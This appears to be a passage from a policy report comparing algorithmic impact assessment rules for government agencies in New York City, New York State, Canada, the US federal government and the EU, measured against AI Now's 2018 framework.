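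Under Local Law 35, agencies report the algorithmic tools they used in the previous year, and the technology office publishes the reports. This requirement restores part of what the council cut from Vacca's bill in 2017. The coalition had campaigned for such a list, but that does not establish that the council took the idea from AI Now's framework. The law also defines "algorithmic tool", settling a question of definition that the Task Force could not resolve. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) uses the same definition and orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

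The fourth annual report, published in March 2026, covered record numbers of agencies and tools. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* described some of the entries, including software that helps select child welfare cases for review, using data on location and demographics. At least one agency and four mayoral offices used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails. These lists give journalists and researchers a place to start, which was one of AI Now's reasons for wanting disclosure. But residents learn of a tool only after an agency has used it, too late to influence the decision to acquire it.

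### The GUARD Act

On 25 November 2025 the council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. City & State (2025) called them at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of such tools. The main bill, Introduction 199, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. It passed 48 to 0, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a page that tracks the bill. The office would:

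- assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them;
- run a public website for comments and questions about particular tools;
- receive complaints;
- take corrective action;
- report a summary of its assessments to the council and the mayor.

A second bill requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public. These standards would cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025). The third bill requires a public list of the AI systems that the office has assessed before deployment.

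City officials had opposed an earlier version of the bill. At a hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard testified that the city was already developing a process for assessing AI risks (citymeetings.nyc, *Feedback on Introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity*, 2024). He warned that the bill might unintentionally dismantle this work and Local Law 35 reporting, and that the new office would take over some duties of the city's human rights commission. The sponsors responded by bringing Local Law 35 and other programmes under the new office.

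The GUARD Act comes closer to the 2018 framework than anything the city had done before. It goes further by naming an office that can take corrective action, whereas Reisman and colleagues did not say which body should have power over agencies. That office also resembles the permanent body in the shadow report. The New York City Council did not mention AI Now or either document when it announced the bills, so any influence is undocumented.

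Two differences concern timing. AI Now wanted the assessment done before an agency signed a contract, whereas an assessment before deployment can come after the agency has paid. The comment website, according to the bill's summary, is for tools that agencies already use, so the benefits office could be suspending payments before claimants had a chance to comment.

New York City spent about $500,000 on its MyCity chatbot, which advised business owners to break the law. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, got rid of it after citing it as an example of his predecessor's waste. A test before launch might have kept the bad advice from the public, but only a review before the purchase could have saved the money. Summaries of the GUARD Act include no mention of continuing access for outside researchers or a right to challenge an assessment in court.

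### A late start for the new office

The intro.nyc page still listed Introduction 199 as awaiting the mayor's action in March 2026, but City & State treated it as law in July. A New York City bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. The office was due by June, and the city's budget included $1.4 million for six employees, but City & State found no sign that the office existed yet.

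Mamdani's senior technology adviser is Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who appears to have edited the shadow report. Her appointment gives the coalition's ideas another way to reach City Hall, but the administration declined to make her available for an interview and did not describe its progress on the law in detail. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who sponsored Introduction 199, said her conversations with Richardson had encouraged her.

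The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's wider record in a follow-up audit in August 2026. In 2023 his office had found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance at a sample of agencies that included the police and child welfare departments. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April 2026. It had developed definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But some of these assessments were voluntary for agencies, and the city still had no complete inventory of AI tools, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal process for complaints from the public.

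The technology office responded by pointing to the record number of tools in its March report. This response does not address the criticism, because agencies decide for themselves what to report, and a longer list can still leave tools out. The auditors' April cut-off came before the new office was due, so their findings predate the GUARD Act's operation. In July, City Hall told City & State that the new office was moving ahead and had six budgeted positions. By 31 August, City Hall had announced nothing more about the new office's work.

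## Which later laws require such assessments, and what did they leave out?

Canada's federal departments must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. US federal agencies must assess their higher-risk AI under a 2025 budget office memo, and public bodies in the European Union face a similar duty from December 2027. New York State enacted assessment duties in 2024 and again in 2025, but repealed both before they took effect. None of these rules gives the public a formal comment period on an assessment or gives outside researchers a continuing right to examine a system.

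### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in April 2019. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that they have significantly changed. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems.

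Reisman and colleagues let each agency define which of its systems are covered, whereas Canada wrote one definition for all of them. Canada's directive covers a system if it replaces or assists human judgment in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes a system that only produces a score for an officer to read before deciding. A federal office with a fraud tool like the one in the earlier example would therefore fall under the directive even if caseworkers made the final decisions. A filter that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is not covered.

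The assessment is an online questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, 65 questions measure risk and carry up to 169 points. Of those points, 55 concern the data a system uses and 52 concern its effects on things such as people's rights, health and income. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of these mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

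The requirements rise with the level. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the main ones were:

- **Level I (0–25%):** no expert review, and the system may decide without a human.
- **Level II (26–50%):** at least one expert reviews the system and the department tells clients that it uses automation, but the system may still decide alone.
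- **Level III (51–75%):** a human makes the final decision, the department publishes a description of the system, and its most senior official approves it.
- **Level IV (76–100%):** at least two experts review the system, and the Treasury Board itself must approve it.

Suppose the fraud tool scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the office has at least 62 mitigation points, it qualifies for the deduction, and the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%. That moves the tool to Level II, where it may suspend payments without a human decision.

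Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody, earn every other point and still reach 87%. Under the instructions, officials who do not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer.

In *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 workshop proposal, Corriveau called scoring the drafters' greatest challenge and said that neither of the two methods they had developed was optimal. He was a government lawyer advising the Secretariat on AI.

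### What the Canadian public can see and contest

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It must publish the second version on the government's open data website. AI Now wanted publication to come earlier, since the department may have already built or bought the system by then. Departments must update their assessments on a schedule, but they choose how often.

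The expert review is the closest Canadian equivalent to researcher access. Reviewers check the questionnaire answers against the evidence and should see the model where possible. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The review is a more thorough check before launch than anything in the 2018 framework, under which outside researchers' access could be delayed until about six months after a system's introduction. But the department chooses the reviewers, keeps the process confidential and may publish only a summary. It doesn't have to invite anyone back once the system is running.

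The directive also addresses trade secrets. When a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to authorise outside auditors. Reisman and colleagues wanted contracts to secure similar rights. The Canadian right belongs to the government, so a university researcher or a legal aid group cannot use it.

The directive gives people no procedure for contesting the assessment, though they can challenge a decision about themselves through existing appeals. An early critique, *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine* (Karanicolas, 2019), discussed feedback from affected communities and a formal process for reporting biased results. The Treasury Board can penalise a department that ignores the directive, but that leaves enforcement inside the government.

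### Did Canada take the idea from AI Now?

The evidence that AI Now's framework directly influenced Canada's directive is inconclusive. Corriveau's proposal describes aims close to AI Now's, including public results that researchers could compare, but does not mention the institute. An account from Université Laval traces the directive to a 2017 white paper on digital disruption and dates the first Canadian assessment to March 2018, a month before AI Now published its framework. The dates do not rule out influence, because AI Now had outlined its idea in a blog post that February. The designs are quite different, since Canada built a scored questionnaire for officials, while AI Now proposed a public procedure with few fixed questions.

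### How much have Canadian departments published?

Kaye (2024) reported in *AI Governance on the Ground*, written for the research group World Privacy Forum, that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the process, told her that quality had improved but remained uneven. IT staff had often written the early assessments without legal or social expertise.

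In November 2025 the government released its first AI register, which lists 409 systems at 42 organisations. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry but did not test the systems. They counted features such as intended users and development status, and coded the descriptions for what they revealed about data, uncertainty and human judgment. The first author did the initial coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not measure how consistently different coders would classify the entries.

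About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and 21% used personal information. Das and colleagues found few completed impact assessments. They also cited a separate register at Western University in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. That is about 12 tools, fewer than the 22 assessments Kaye counted, so the two figures probably cover different tools or periods.

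The 4% figure is not a compliance rate, because tools that translate documents or search case law may fall outside the directive, as do unchanged systems from before April 2020. Also, 44% of systems in the federal register were still in development, so their final assessments were not yet due. The figures still show that someone looking up a government tool will seldom find an assessment of it.

The register also contains little information about how officials use the tools. The border agency's Fuzzy Search flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data. Das and colleagues found almost nothing about how officers interpret its flags. They could not find Chinook, a widely criticised tool for processing visa and permit applications, under that name. The government may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who had heard of Chinook would not know where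 to look.

A published assessment can provide more than a register entry. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts unemployment insurance recalculations is 20 pages long. It explains that the model is meant to clear a backlog by directing officers to the cases that matter most to claimants or the programme. The register also has an entry for the model, but readers need the assessment to learn how the department justified using it.

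### New York State's two repeals

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's first law on the subject, the LOADinG Act, in December 2024. It required state agencies to keep meaningful human review over systems that affected public benefits or people's rights. The act also required them to prepare impact assessments and send them to the governor and legislature, according to Byte Back, a technology law newsletter. On 14 February 2025, Hochul signed amendments that removed both duties before they took effect. The amending bill, A433 (New York State Assembly, 2025), replaced them with public lists of the tools that agencies use for employment decisions, such as hiring and pay. It also created a statewide inventory of AI systems that affect the public.

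Legislators tried again with S7599, which extended to local governments, school districts and public universities. The bill would have required each agency to disclose its automated tools, assess them at least every two years and publish the results. If an assessment found discriminatory outcomes, the agency would have had to stop using the tool at once. Reisman and colleagues had suggested the same two-year interval, but the duty to stop goes further than their framework, under which stopping a tool depended on a challenge. These similarities do not show that the sponsors used AI Now's work.

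Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). On 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026), she signed a second bill, S8831, which repealed the whole article on disclosure and assessments. The article would have taken effect that December. Neither law now requires assessments, although anyone who reads only the first record will conclude that New York does.

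S8831, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), requires local governments and public universities to list their automated employment tools, but only "to the extent feasible". A county benefits office in New York could adopt the fraud tool without listing or assessing it under these laws, because the tool does not make employment decisions. New York City's separate GUARD Act applies only to city agencies.

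Both repeals kept the job protections, which bar public bodies from using AI to dismiss employees or take over their existing duties. The union New York State United Teachers (2025) backed S7599 because it would extend these protections to school, university and municipal staff. The union also wanted humans to make important decisions about the public, but that requirement did not survive. Benefit claimants, who would have gained most from the assessments, have no comparable organisation to bargain for them.

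### The federal memos

In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which required US federal agencies to assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and expected benefits, its risks and the quality of its data. Agencies also had to test the system, consult affected communities, look for discrimination and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. They had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements by 1 December 2024, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

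The Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memo kept the impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, along with testing, monitoring, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a review by someone in the agency who had not worked on the system. It added a cost analysis. It dropped the specific duties to reduce discrimination and to notify people of adverse decisions, and agencies now seek public feedback only where they consider it appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

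Under both memos, agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but not the assessments themselves. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system. The memos therefore kept the part of AI Now's proposal that agencies can carry out themselves and left out most of what would let outsiders check the work. A new administration can also rewrite the requirements without a vote in Congress, as happened in 2025.

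### Europe, and the move to private companies

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The organisation sends the results to a regulator. Public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database, although entries on policing and migration are not open to the public.

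The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explained that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start for this group of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed that as a fixed date. Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). Public authorities have until August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin.

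The EU's AI Act comes closer than the other laws to AI Now's challenge step. Anyone with grounds to think an organisation has broken the Act can complain to a regulator, without having to show that the system harmed them personally. They could argue, for example, that a benefits office had skipped its assessment. It would be harder to argue that an assessment was poor, because the public sees at most a summary.

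The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require private companies to carry out impact assessments. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* notes that the 2019 version covered large firms whose systems affected sensitive parts of people's lives. That version let each company decide whether to publish its assessment. Later versions, introduced in 2022, 2023 and 2025, would require companies to send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish limited information. No version has become law. Applying assessments to companies covers many more decisions, but it weakens the original argument for openness, which rested on the public's right to know what its own government is doing.

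The table compares the regimes with the five elements of the 2018 framework.

| Regime | Self-assessment | Public notice | Public comment | Researcher access | Challenge | Link to AI Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes, scored | Final assessment published | Not required | Reviewers chosen by the department | Individual decisions only | Possible, not established |
| New York State laws now in force | No | State AI inventory and lists of employment tools | No | No | No | Not documented |
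| US memo M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Inventory of uses | Feedback where appropriate | No, internal review | Individual decisions only | Shared ancestry |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, from December 2027 | Summary from public bodies | No | No | Complaint to a regulator | Shared ancestry |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act bills | Yes, by companies | Limited | No | No | Action by public enforcers | Shared ancestry |

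"Shared ancestry" means that a regime belongs to the same tradition of environmental, privacy and human rights assessments as the 2018 framework, but no documents show that the framework influenced it.

### AI Now's change of emphasis

In 2021, AI Now published *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups. They reviewed more than 40 policies from over 20 governments, including impact assessments, audits and public registers. Most of the policies were too new for there to be much evidence of their effects. To improve these policies, the three groups recommended binding legal duties, clear definitions and real public participation.

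By 2023 the institute was more sceptical, arguing in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* that relying on audits could strengthen the technology companies they were meant to restrain. Companies could influence the standards and control access to their systems, leaving people with far fewer resources to find harm. A narrow technical test might also make a product look acceptable without addressing the more important question of whether anyone should use it. AI Now wanted companies to have to show that their products were safe, and favoured firm legal limits on some uses.

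This is a strong objection to relying on assessments alone, and much of it applies to Canada's questionnaire, which officials can complete without asking whether the system should exist. But a ban covers only the uses that legislators have identified as unacceptable. For other uses, an agency still has to examine a system before using it, and an audit of the results cannot begin until the system has made decisions about people.

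Canadian immigration lawyers have found the assessments useful despite their faults. Kaye reported that they are the main public source for William Tao, who represents immigrants and refugees, on the automated systems that affect his clients. He and his colleagues had asked for the department's analyses of how its tools affect different groups, with little success. The department then published one alongside its assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people. The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the tool categorised applicants. The directive requires departments to complete such an analysis, but not to publish it.
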